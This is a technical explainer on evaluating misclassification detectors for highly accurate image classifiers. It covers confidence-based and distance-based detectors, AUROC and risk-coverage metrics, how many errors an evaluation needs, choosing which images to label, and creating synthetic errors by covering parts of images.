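# Generating realistic misclassifications to evaluate error detectors for high-accuracy image classifiers

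## Image classifiers, error detectors and how detectors are scored

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and on many tasks the good ones are right nearly all the time. Their remaining mistakes are hard to spot because the program returns a class name whether it is right or wrong. An error detector is a rule or model that scores how likely each of a classifier's predictions is to be wrong. The classifier's operator can then accept the predictions with low scores and pass the rest to a person or a slower system.

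Testing a detector requires wrong predictions, and an accurate classifier makes very few. A classifier that is right on 99.7% of 10,000 labelled test images makes only 30 errors. Evaluators therefore produce more by altering images until the classifier fails or by finding new images that it misclassifies. An error is synthetic if someone altered or generated the image to make the classifier fail, and real if nobody altered the image for the test. However, a detector may do well on synthetic errors and badly on real ones, or the reverse.

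### What a classifier outputs

Inside the network, a stack of layers turns the pixels into a list of several hundred numbers, the feature vector. A last layer turns the features into one number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function converts these into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The prediction $\hat{y}$ is the class with the largest $p_k$. That largest value is not a reliable estimate of the chance that the prediction is right, because the exponential turns modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a digit classifier and got an average top probability of 91%.

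### Kinds of detector

The detectors that need the least computation use only these output probabilities. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability the classifier gives its chosen class, and the error score is $1 - \max_k p_k$. Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. For example, the outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same MSP, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95. In practice, the choice between them seems to matter little. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.9230 for MSP and 0.9233 for entropy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct prediction.

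Using softmax outputs this way is older than deep learning; Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, trace it to work from 1995. Hendrycks and Gimpel made MSP the standard baseline. Their AUROC was 97% on handwritten digits, where the classifier erred on 1.69% of test images, 93% on CIFAR-10 (4.96% errors) and 87% on the hundred-class CIFAR-100 (20.7% errors). The wrong predictions on digits still had an average top probability of 86%, so MSP was useful for ranking predictions but a poor guide to the actual chance of error.

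MSP has an easily missed numerical problem with very accurate classifiers. Their top probabilities are so close to 1 that the computer rounds many of them to exactly 1, so MSP can no longer rank those predictions. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, measured this effect on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 98.76% accuracy. The AUROC of MSP was 85.9% with ordinary 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit numbers. At 99.7% accuracy the problem is likely to be at least as bad, and an evaluator who overlooks it will be comparing new detectors with a baseline weakened by rounding.

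Other detectors score a prediction by how far the image's feature vector lies from those of training images in the predicted class. Gogulapati measured the distance to the class average, which alone reached an AUROC of only 0.8224. A fitted combination of distance, MSP and entropy reached 0.8814, still worse than MSP alone. To explain results like these, Shin and Kim (2026) argue in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that most distance measures mainly capture how well the classes separate, which MSP already reflects. But MSP misses some information because it is a single number, so it responds to small changes along only one direction in feature space, out of 768 in one network they studied. Their detector, CANARY, removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most. It then measures the remaining distance to the 100th nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class,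 and combines that distance with MSP. CANARY equalled or beat MSP in 382 of 385 combinations of network and test condition.

A trained error predictor is an additional model that learns from examples which predictions are wrong. The best known is ConfidNet, from Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*. They freeze the classifier, attach five more layers to its features, and train those layers to estimate the probability that the classifier gave to the *true* class. This target is sensible because a prediction must be right if the true class has more than half the probability, and wrong if it has less than $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet's AUROC was 92.1%, compared with 91.5% for MSP. However, Jaeger and colleagues found that no method they tested, including ConfidNet, beat softmax confidence across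 a realistic range of conditions. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds, was 14.3% with ConfidNet and 6.2% with MSP.

Some developers also include synthesised failures in a detector's training, which *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) describes as effective. A test with the same kind of synthetic error would favour such a detector, so evaluators should check whether it was trained this way.

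### The failure label

To score a detector one needs to know which predictions were wrong. For image $i$ with true class $y_i$ and predicted class $\hat{y}_i$, the failure label is

$$e_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_i \neq y_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Much research uses a different label, which is 1 when the image is unusual compared with the training data, whether or not the classifier gets it right. This label often disagrees with the error label. For example, a classifier of apes and bears may correctly classify an ape of a breed that was not in its training data, and misclassify an ordinary photograph of a bear. A detector that flags the ape and accepts the bear has detected unusual images correctly but misjudged both images as an error detector.

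An experiment by Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, shows how much this matters. They built two detectors for a CIFAR-10 classifier, one using the classifier's own features and the other using features from a separate network trained to reconstruct images. They tested both on ordinary images and copies with altered brightness. The detector with the separate network was far better at recognising altered images, but mediocre at detecting errors. Their figures imply that it flagged 57% of errors and 45% of correct predictions. The other detector flagged 23% of each, which is no better than flagging at random.

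Detecting unusual images is a legitimate task, which Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguished from detecting misclassifications in 2016. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) combines the two tasks by giving each input two scores, and reports the lowest error rate attainable at each share of accepted inputs. In the 99.7% example, every image belongs to a class the classifier was trained on, so detectors should be scored against the failure label.

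### Metrics, on ten predictions

The table holds ten predictions in order of rising error score. Predictions 7 and 10 are wrong.

| Prediction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Error score $s$ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
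| Failure label $e$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let $N$ be the number of predictions and $E$ the number of errors, here 10 and 2. The detector flags a prediction when its score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Recall is the share of errors flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct predictions flagged:

$$\text{recall}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : e_i = 1,\ s_i > \tau\}}{E}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : e_i = 0,\ s_i > \tau\}}{N - E}$$

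At $\tau = 0.25$, the detector flags predictions 9 and 10, so recall is 1/2 and the false-alarm rate is 1/8. Lowering the threshold to 0.12 flags predictions 7 to 10, which raises recall to 1 and the false-alarm rate to 2/8.

AUROC removes the choice of threshold. It compares every error with every correct prediction and counts how often the error has the higher score, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{E(N-E)} \sum_{i:\,e_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,e_j=0} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \right)$$

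Pairing each of the two errors with each of the eight correct predictions gives 16 pairs. Prediction 10 scores higher than all eight correct predictions and prediction 7 scores higher than six, so the AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, $\#\{i : s_i \le \tau\}/N$. At $\tau = 0.25$ it is 0.8, and one of the eight accepted predictions is wrong, an error rate of 0.125. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages that error rate over all coverages. With the predictions in order of rising score, and $R_k$ the error rate among the first $k$,

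$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

In the table, $R_1$ to $R_6$ are zero and the other four values are 1/7, 1/8, 1/9 and 2/10. They sum to 0.579, so the AURC is 0.0579 (lower is better).

Even a perfect detector cannot reach zero, because at full coverage it has to accept the errors too. Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract the best value possible at the given accuracy, which is the AURC with all the errors in last place. The result is the excess AURC, or e-AURC:

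$$\text{e-AURC} = \text{AURC} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\frac{i}{N-E+i}$$

For ten predictions with two errors, the best value is (1/9 + 2/10)/10 = 0.0311, and e-AURC is 0.0579 − 0.0311 = 0.0268. Geifman and colleagues give an integral that approximates the best value. It is accurate for thousands of images but gives 0.0215 on this small set, so the exact sum is safer.

Researchers disagree about which of these summaries to trust. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC, on the ground that some detection methods change the classifier as well. Such a method can add easily spotted errors and so earn a higher AUROC, whereas AURC counts the added errors against it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC puts far too much weight on errors with high confidence. The ten predictions bear them out. With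 the two errors in places 5 and 6, AUROC is 0.5 and AURC is 0.149. With the errors in places 1 and 10, AUROC is still 0.5, but AURC doubles to 0.303. Their alternative, AUGRC, averages the share of *all* predictions that are both wrong and accepted, and it follows directly from AUROC and the accuracy $a$:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

This gives 0.10 for both of those arrangements, and 0.04 for the one in the table.

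Another criticism of e-AURC is that it still depends on the classifier's accuracy, although the subtraction was meant to remove that dependence. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) proposes dividing it by the e-AURC of a random detector, so that 0 is ideal and 1 is random; the detector in the table scores 0.159. The dependence does not matter when several detectors share one fixed classifier and one set of images, since accuracy is the same for all of them. It does matter when an evaluator adds altered images, because the error rate then depends on the mix of original and altered images. The excessive weight on confident errors is a problem in either case.

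### Why high accuracy leaves so little to measure

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector here, because a detector that never flags anything is correct on 99.7% of predictions in the running example but finds none of the 30 errors. Recall is more informative but coarse, since each error changes it by 3.3 percentage points, and any score is very uncertain with so few errors. Gogulapati's classifier, at 92.92% accuracy, made 708 errors on 10,000 test images. An evaluator would have to label about 236,000 images to collect that many errors from the 99.7% classifier.

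At this accuracy, AURC becomes very sensitive to single errors. With 30 errors in 10,000, its best possible value is about 0.0000047, and random scores give about 0.003. A single error on the image where the classifier is most confident adds 0.00098, about a third of the random total. The same error can lower AUROC by at most 0.033. One wrong label can therefore distort AURC if it makes a confident, correct prediction count as an error. In a CIFAR-10 comparison by Traub and colleagues, a few confident failures out of several hundred gave the better AURC to the method with lower accuracy and worse ranking, and the images in question had ambiguous or wrong labels.

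The shortage of errors also affects how detectors are trained. Corbière and colleagues tried training ConfidNet on held-out images, which might be expected to contain more mistakes than the training set. For one digit classifier, a standard summary of precision and recall on errors fell from 57% to 33%, because the small held-out set contained too few errors. They suggested generating errors artificially as future work.

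Evaluators now have three main ways to get more errors. They can cover part of the object, and *OASIC* (2026) reports that covers with the texture of vegetation or rubble hurt a classifier's performance more than plain grey ones. They can apply a computed degradation such as noise, blur or fog to the whole image, usually at several fixed strengths. Or they can use an image generator to make new pictures of a known class, or search a large pool of pictures, and keep the ones the classifier gets wrong.

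### What "realistic" can mean

People may mean any of three conditions when they call a synthetic error realistic, and an image can meet one but fail the others.

One condition is that the image could occur in use. Guerin and colleagues require the test images in any safety evaluation to represent the conditions in which the system will run. Whether an image qualifies depends on the application, since heavy fog is plausible in images from a road camera but not from a microscope.

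Another is label preservation, which means the image still shows the class its label names. If a leaf hides the whole bird, the photograph may look natural, but it is no longer fair to expect the answer "bird". Searching for hard images causes a related problem, because it also collects images whose labels were wrong from the start. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) examined the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All 66 supervised classifiers in the study got the same 1,892 images wrong, and 61% of those images had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. A detector that gives a mislabelled image a low error score may well be right, but the evaluation will penalize it.

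The hardest condition to check is that the classifier fails on the synthetic image in the same way as on real images. If the correct predictions are held fixed, AUROC depends only on the distribution of the detector's scores on the errors, so synthetic errors give the right AUROC if their scores have the same distribution as those of real errors. If an evaluator replaced error 7 in the table, which has a score of 0.15, with a heavily blurred image that scores 0.50, AUROC would rise from 0.875 to 1 even though the detector had not improved. The distributions also have to match for every detector being compared. Synthetic errors might reproduce the MSP values of real errors but lie in different parts of feature space, which would distort the results of a distance-based detector. Some evidence suggests that the kind of image affects such comparisons. Shin and Kim found that CANARY's advantage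 over MSP was largest on natural shifts, where the test images differ from the training images because of how people collected them, and smaller on computed corruptions, so an evaluator who used only corruptions would have underestimated that advantage.

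## How many errors an evaluation needs

The 30 errors in the running example are real misclassifications, except any caused by wrong labels, so an evaluator should work out what can be learned from them before making synthetic ones. Thirty errors are enough to identify a very poor detector, but usually too few to distinguish between two good ones.

### Recall from 30 errors

Suppose a detector flags 27 of the 30 errors, a measured recall of 90%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method for proportions, gives the range of true recall that fits this count. For $k$ flagged errors out of $n$, the 95% limits are quantiles of the beta distribution:

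$$\text{lower} = B^{-1}(0.025;\ k,\ n-k+1), \qquad \text{upper} = B^{-1}(0.975;\ k+1,\ n-k)$$

If a detector flags 27 of 30 errors, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is 73.5% to 97.9%. If the true recall were 73.5%, the detector would flag 27 or more of 30 errors only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 97.9%, it would flag 27 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The detector might therefore miss anywhere from about one error in four to one in fifty. Even a detector that flags all 30 has a lower limit of 88.4% on its recall. For a detector that flags 270 of 300, the interval narrows to about 86% to 93%.

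The false-alarm rate does not have this problem, because there are 9,970 correct predictions. A measured rate of 5% is accurate to about 0.4 percentage points. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, express the difficulty as a formula. If the true recall is $G$, the base rate is $\varepsilon$ and the evaluator labels $n$ random images, the variance of the measured recall is approximately

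$$\frac{G(1-G)}{n\,\varepsilon}$$

The expected number of errors is $n\varepsilon$, so a base rate ten times lower requires ten times as many labels to yield the same number. At 90% recall and a 0.3% base rate, estimating recall with a standard error of 2 percentage points requires 75,000 labels.

### The standard error of AUROC

AUROC uses the whole ranking, but it too depends mainly on the number of errors. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave radiologists a formula for its standard error. With $A$ for the AUROC, $E$ errors and $N-E$ correct predictions, it is

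$$\text{SE}(A) = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (E-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (N-E-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{E\,(N-E)}}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random errors both score higher than a random correct prediction, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random error scores higher than two random correct predictions. An evaluator who has no scores yet can use the approximations $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$.

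At an AUROC of 0.90, these give $Q_1 = 0.818$ and $Q_2 = 0.853$. With 30 errors and 9,970 correct predictions, the standard error is 0.038, so the 95% interval is about 0.83 to 0.97. With 300 errors, the standard error is 0.012 and the interval is 0.88 to 0.92.

With thousands of correct predictions, the formula reduces to roughly $\sqrt{(Q_2 - A^2)/E}$, or $0.206/\sqrt{E}$ at this AUROC. Halving the standard error takes four times as many errors, and extra correct predictions hardly help. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a reader rated 51 abnormal and 58 normal brain scans, giving an AUROC of 0.893 with a standard error of 0.032. The running example has a larger standard error, 0.038, even though its test set has almost a hundred times as many images.

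The approximations for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ assume that scores follow exponential distributions. Cortes and Mohri, in *Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC Curve*, say that the argument that this assumption gives an upper bound on the variance is loose. The approximations are good enough for planning, but once the scores exist, it is better to estimate $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ from them or to resample the images.

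A shortage of errors makes a detector's score imprecise, but not necessarily poor. In *Probing Network Decisions*, Joung, Lee and Choi (2025) trained a small network to predict from a classifier's features whether each prediction was right. They set its threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions and measured the share of errors that it also accepted. They attribute high shares to the small number of errors in the test set, but their results do not fit that explanation. The share was lowest, at 3.6%, on handwritten digits, where there were 51 correct predictions for every error, and highest, at 69%, on CIFAR-10, where there were fewer than four. The difficulty of the task probably matters more here than the number of errors.

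### Comparing two detectors on the same images

Evaluators often only need to know which of two detectors is better, and this takes fewer errors if they run both on the same images. Some sets of 30 errors happen to be easier to detect than others, but using the same set for both detectors largely cancels this variation in the difference between their scores.

Suppose two detectors with the same false-alarm rate flag 27 and 21 errors out of 30. If each were tested on its own set of 30 errors, equally good detectors would differ by at least this much about 10% of the time. If they share the 30 errors, only the errors on which they disagree matter. If the better detector flags everything the other does and six more, there are six disagreements. Each would be equally likely to favor either detector if they were equally good, so all six would favor the same one only $2 \times (1/2)^6 = 3\%$ of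 the time. However, the same totals could come from 12 disagreements split nine to three, and a split at least that uneven would occur 15% of the time. Using the same errors for both detectors therefore helps only when they tend to catch and miss the same ones.

The same holds for AUROC, where the variance of the difference is

$$\text{Var}(A_1 - A_2) = \text{Var}(A_1) + \text{Var}(A_2) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A_1, A_2)$$

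If both AUROCs have standard error $s$ and the correlation between them is $r$, the standard error of the difference is $s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. With 30 errors, this is 0.053 for separate images and 0.024 for shared images with $r = 0.8$. Combining it with the approximation above gives the number of errors needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level:

$$E \approx \frac{7.85 \times 2(1-r)(Q_2 - A^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

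The table applies this to detectors with AUROCs near 0.90. The smallest entries are rough, since the formula assumes a normal distribution.

| Difference in AUROC | Separate images ($r = 0$) | Shared, $r = 0.5$ | Shared, $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 67 | 33 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 270 | 130 | 54 |
| 0.02 | 1,670 | 840 | 330 |

With 30 errors and $r = 0.8$, the smallest difference an evaluator can expect to detect is about 0.07. If the detectors are tested on separate images, with 30 errors each, it rises to 0.15, which is more than the gap between 0.90 and a perfect score.

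Sample-size calculations for medical tests show a similar reduction. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, found that raising the correlation between two tests' scores from 0.3 to 0.8 cut the required sample by 68% for continuous scores. They assumed equal numbers of positive and negative cases and a baseline AUROC of 0.80. Even in their most favourable scenario, detecting an AUROC difference of 0.02 required 909 cases per group.

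Gogulapati resampled the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images 2,000 times and recomputed every detector's AUROC on each resample. Adding feature distance to a combination of MSP and entropy lowered AUROC by 0.042, with a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.049. By the Hanley-McNeil formula, testing the two detectors on separate sets of images, each with 708 errors, would have given an interval about three times as wide. With only 30 errors, the interval would be roughly 0.042 ± 0.034 for detectors tested on the same images and 0.042 ± 0.10 for detectors tested on separate sets, so only the comparison on the same images would have detected the loss. Entropy and MSP differed by 0.0003, which was too little to detect even with 708 errors. These intervals account for the choice of test images but not for variation between training runs, since Gogulapati trained the classifier once.

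### Certifying an error rate

An operator may also want assurance that accepted predictions will rarely be wrong. Gogulapati tested this on the same classifier, using separate calibration sets of 250, 500 and 1,000 labelled images. For each threshold, he counted the accepted images and the errors among them, then computed a Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the error rate. A threshold qualified if this limit was at most 5%. Because he examined 315 combinations of detector, threshold and calibration size, he allowed each limit a 0.05/315 chance of being too low.

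The table gives the share of test images that each detector could accept under this guarantee.

| Detector | AUROC | 250 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.9230 | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.9233 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| MSP + entropy | 0.9235 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| MSP + entropy + distance | 0.8814 | none | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Distance | 0.8224 | none | none | 62.0% |

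With 250 images, neither detector that used distance had a qualifying threshold. To qualify, a threshold has to accept at least 171 images with no errors, or 220 with one, so the detector has to keep nearly all errors out of the most trusted two-thirds of the images. On the test set, the 5,000 most trusted images contained 8 errors when ranked by entropy and 34 when ranked by all three signals combined.

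A 5% error limit is trivial for a 99.7% accurate classifier, so its operators will want a stricter one. Suppose they fix one threshold in advance and want 95% confidence that at most one accepted prediction in 1,000 is wrong. They need 2,995 accepted images with no errors, which a test set of 10,000 images may well supply. For a limit of one in 10,000, they need 29,956 accepted images with no errors, about three times the whole test set.

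### Labelling more images

The simplest way to get more real errors is to label more randomly chosen images. The sample needs no correction, and the errors appear in the same proportions as in use, provided the new images come from the same source. However, at a 0.3% base rate, collecting 300 errors takes about 100,000 labelled images. At ten seconds an image, labelling the 90,000 beyond the existing test set would take 250 hours. The labels must also be wrong much less often than the classifier, or many of the apparent errors will be labelling mistakes.

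### Choosing which images to label

An evaluator can find more errors per label by favouring images that the classifier probably got wrong. The labelled set then contains too many difficult images, but weights can correct for this. An image with ten times the usual chance of selection counts one-tenth as much.

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, used this idea to estimate a classifier's average loss, which is its error rate if each wrong prediction counts 1 and each right one 0. From a pool of $N$ images, the evaluator draws $M$ one at a time without replacement. At step $m$, random drawing would give each remaining image the same probability, $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$. The evaluator instead draws image $i_m$ with probability $q(i_m)$, labels it and multiplies its loss by the weight

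$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\cdot\frac{u_m - q(i_m)}{q(i_m)}$$

If $q(i_m) = u_m$ throughout, every weight is 1. For other choices of $q$, the average of the weighted losses is still an unbiased estimate of the pool's average loss, as long as every remaining image has some chance of selection. The best $q$ would be proportional to the true loss, which is unknown before labelling, so a second model has to predict it.

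Kossen and colleagues used groups of separately trained networks as guide models. They needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and about half as many on CIFAR-100. The classifier's own entropy was a worse guide because it predicted very low losses for confident mistakes. For one classifier trained on only 250 clothing images, choosing by entropy was worse than choosing at random.

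More recent results are less favourable to the original method. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, found that random labelling beat it on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They think that the guide model predicted the losses poorly, which produces badly chosen weights and a noisier estimate. Their remedy uses another model's predictions for every image in the pool. If $\ell_i$ is the true loss on image $i$, $\tilde{\ell}_i$ is the loss that would result if the other model's label were correct, and $\tilde{R}$ is the average of $\tilde{\ell}_i$ over the pool, they apply the weights to

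$$\ell_i - \lambda(\tilde{\ell}_i - \tilde{R})$$

The subtracted term averages zero over the pool, so it adds no bias when $\lambda$ is fixed. If the other model is informative, the remaining values vary less and the estimate is more precise. With up to 500 labels, this method beat random selection in every image test except one, where it did about as well. Its confidence intervals were also narrower and reached their stated reliability with fewer labels.

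Those savings may not carry over to a classifier that is 99.7% accurate, for which labeling 500 random images would reveal only one or two errors. The other model would also have to be right where the classifier is wrong. If the other model were 95% accurate, it would disagree with the classifier on about 5% of images, nearly always because of its own mistakes.

Testing a detector also requires estimating recall rather than average loss. Marchant and Rubinstein's method estimates recall and whole precision-recall curves. It selects images for labeling in batches and uses the labels from each batch to improve the selection probabilities for the next. It matched or beat the alternatives in six of seven tests. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) addresses evaluation on rare categories with very few labels. It reports that most competing methods either need hundreds to thousands of labels before they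 start or assume that thousands will be available.

Even so, finding more errors does not always make an estimate of recall more precise. In Gogulapati's counts, the 1,000 images with the lowest MSP contained 425 of the 708 errors, and the other 9,000 contained 283. Suppose an evaluator labels all of those 1,000 and a random 900 of the rest, giving each of the 900 a weight of 10. This would reveal about 453 errors, compared with about 135 if the 1,900 images were chosen at random. But if MSP flags only the 1,000 images, its recall also depends on how many errors it misses, and only about 28 of the 453 are missed errors. The standard error of recall is about 4 percentage points with either method. Extra labels are more useful among the confident predictions, where a confidence-based detector misses errors.

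### Searching for confident mistakes

Some methods search unlabelled photographs for high-confidence errors. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, measured how much they had to alter each image before the classifier changed its answer. They then labelled the images that needed much less alteration than others the classifier was similarly confident about. The alterations only determine which original images to label, so any error found this way is real.

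The search was judged by the ratio of errors found to errors expected from the classifier's stated confidence. For example, 20 predictions at 90% confidence should include two errors, so finding four gives a ratio of 2. On photographs of cats and dogs, the ratio was about 4 after 20 labels and still above 2 after 50. With random selection, it stayed near 1. Labelling the least confident predictions found more errors in total, but no more than their confidence implied.

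A ratio of 4 is less helpful when errors are very rare. If the stated confidence implies a 0.3% error rate, the search would find about one error per 83 labels instead of one per 333. At that rate, finding 270 more errors would take over 22,000 labels, and in the experiment the ratio fell as the search went on. More seriously, the method always takes the images at the top of its list, so the others have no chance of selection and no weighting can turn the result into an estimate of recall on errors in general.

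*Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2023) searches for groups of similar errors instead. After each round of labelling, the method updates its estimate of where errors are likely, then picks a varied set of images that are likely to be misclassified. It counts a group only if the group contains a minimum number of connected errors, and treats isolated errors as noise. This is useful to a developer who wants to repair the classifier, but a detector has to catch isolated errors too.

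### Pooling training runs and using a weaker classifier

An evaluator with no labelling budget can train the same classifier several times from different random starting points. Ten runs with 30 errors each give 300 errors without any new labels. Training can be quick. Gogulapati's classifier took 47 minutes on one graphics processor, so ten runs would take about eight hours.

The 300 errors are not independent, however, because the runs are likely to fail on many of the same photographs. Guo's finding that 66 ImageNet classifiers all misclassified the same 1,892 images suggests how large the overlap can be. Medical studies have the same problem when one patient contributes several cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that the Hanley-McNeil formula may then understate the uncertainty. If $m$ runs fail on the same $E$ photographs, and $\rho$ is the correlation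 between a detector's results on the same photograph in different runs, the errors are worth about

$$\frac{mE}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten runs, 30 photographs and $\rho = 0.5$, that is 55 rather than 300. An evaluator who resamples should draw whole photographs, keeping all ten predictions for each one together. Pooling also changes the question slightly, since the result describes the detector's average performance over training runs and not its performance on the one classifier in use.

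Using a weaker classifier is an even easier way to get errors. One with 97% accuracy makes 300 errors on the same 10,000 images, but the 99.7% classifier makes only 30, so it classifies at least 270 of those 300 images correctly. A detector that does well on the weaker classifier's errors may be catching mistakes that the better one never makes. The weaker classifier also has different features and less extreme probabilities, which can hide the rounding problem that affects MSP at high accuracy.

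The way the evaluator weakens the classifier also affects which errors it makes. Bennette and colleagues trained one classifier without photographs of black cats, and its accuracy on cats and dogs was 81%. Many of the confident mistakes their search found were light-furred dogs, or dogs on a light background, classified as cats. A detector could do well on such errors by learning about fur colour. Weaker classifiers are reasonable for checking code or discarding a detector that barely works, but not for choosing between good detectors.

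### When to make synthetic errors

If the intended claim requires $E$ errors and errors occur at base rate $b$, the evaluator needs to label about $E/b$ randomly chosen images. Synthetic errors become necessary when that number exceeds the labelling budget even after any saving from weighted selection. The evaluator should confirm the saving in a pilot, because selection based on a poor guide can be worse than random labelling.

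In the running example, detecting an AUROC difference of 0.10 between two highly correlated detectors takes about 13 errors, so the existing 30 are enough. Detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 330 errors, which requires about 110,000 labels. If the savings that Kossen and colleagues reported held at this accuracy, it would still require 28,000 to 55,000 labels. An evaluator who can get only 10,000 more labels will need synthetic errors to detect the smaller difference.

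Synthetic errors are also necessary, whatever the budget, to test conditions that the collected images do not contain, such as fog when every photograph was taken in a dry summer. In both cases, the evaluator should not use the 30 real errors to design the synthetic ones, so that the real errors can serve as an independent check.

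## Making errors by covering part of the image

Covering part of an image is the simplest way to turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. In the running example, the evaluator takes the 9,970 test images that the classifier gets right, covers part of each and runs the classifier again. Any prediction that changes is now wrong and counts as a synthetic error, as long as the image still shows its class. The evaluator already has the labels, so the method requires only computing time.

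The evaluator has to choose where the cover goes, what it looks like and how much it hides. *OccRob* (2023), a paper on proving that a network is robust to occlusion, gives an example in which a 5 × 5 pixel patch makes a classifier mistake a 70 km/h sign for a 30 km/h sign. A patch that small would rarely fool an accurate classifier if its position and colour were random, so tests that use random covers need much larger ones.

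### Where to put the cover

Fong and Vedaldi (2019), in *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification*, tried several ways of covering parts of 224 × 224 pixel images to train better classifiers. The same methods work for testing. They divided the image into a 4 × 4 grid and covered each cell with a fixed probability, or placed up to eight squares at random. The random squares could overlap or extend past the edge, so the covered area varied from image to image. They also calculated which square contributed most to the classifier's response and covered that one.

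A grid gives the best control over how much of the image is covered, but the cells should not be too large. If the evaluator covers each cell independently with probability 0.34 and the object exactly fills one cell, the object is completely hidden in 34% of images, so those images no longer show their class. With cells half as wide, the object fills four cells, and the chance of covering all four is $0.34^4$, or 1.3%.

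Covering the most informative region of an image causes more failures than covering other regions of the same size. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find this region for a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches, here 196 of them, and converts each into a list of numbers called a token. The network can still run when some tokens are missing, so Kang and colleagues removed one token at a time and recorded how far the probability of the true class fell. In some ImageNet classes, many images had influential patches outside the object, for example on a watermark. Covering a watermark can cause an error while the whole object stays visible, which keeps the label valid. However, such errors represent only one kind of failure, dependence on the background.

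### What the cover should look like

The cover can be filled with a plain colour (black, white, mid-grey or the average colour of the dataset), random noise, a texture or a cut-out of another object. *OASIC* covered parts of photographs of 196 kinds of car with irregular, smooth-edged masks, filled with grey or with cut-outs of foliage, smoke or rubble. As noted earlier, it found that textured covers do more harm than grey ones. Smoke did less harm than foliage and rubble. *OASIC* also mapped which parts of the image the classifier relied on. With grey covers, the classifier relied mostly on the visible parts of the car, but with foliage and rubble it often relied on the cover itself.

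A textured cover can therefore cause an error by hiding information or by adding misleading detail. An evaluator can separate these effects by using each mask twice, once filled with grey and once with a texture such as foliage. If the classifier is right with grey and wrong with foliage, the hidden area cannot fully explain the error, because it is the same in both images. A person can probably still recognise the object in many of these cases.

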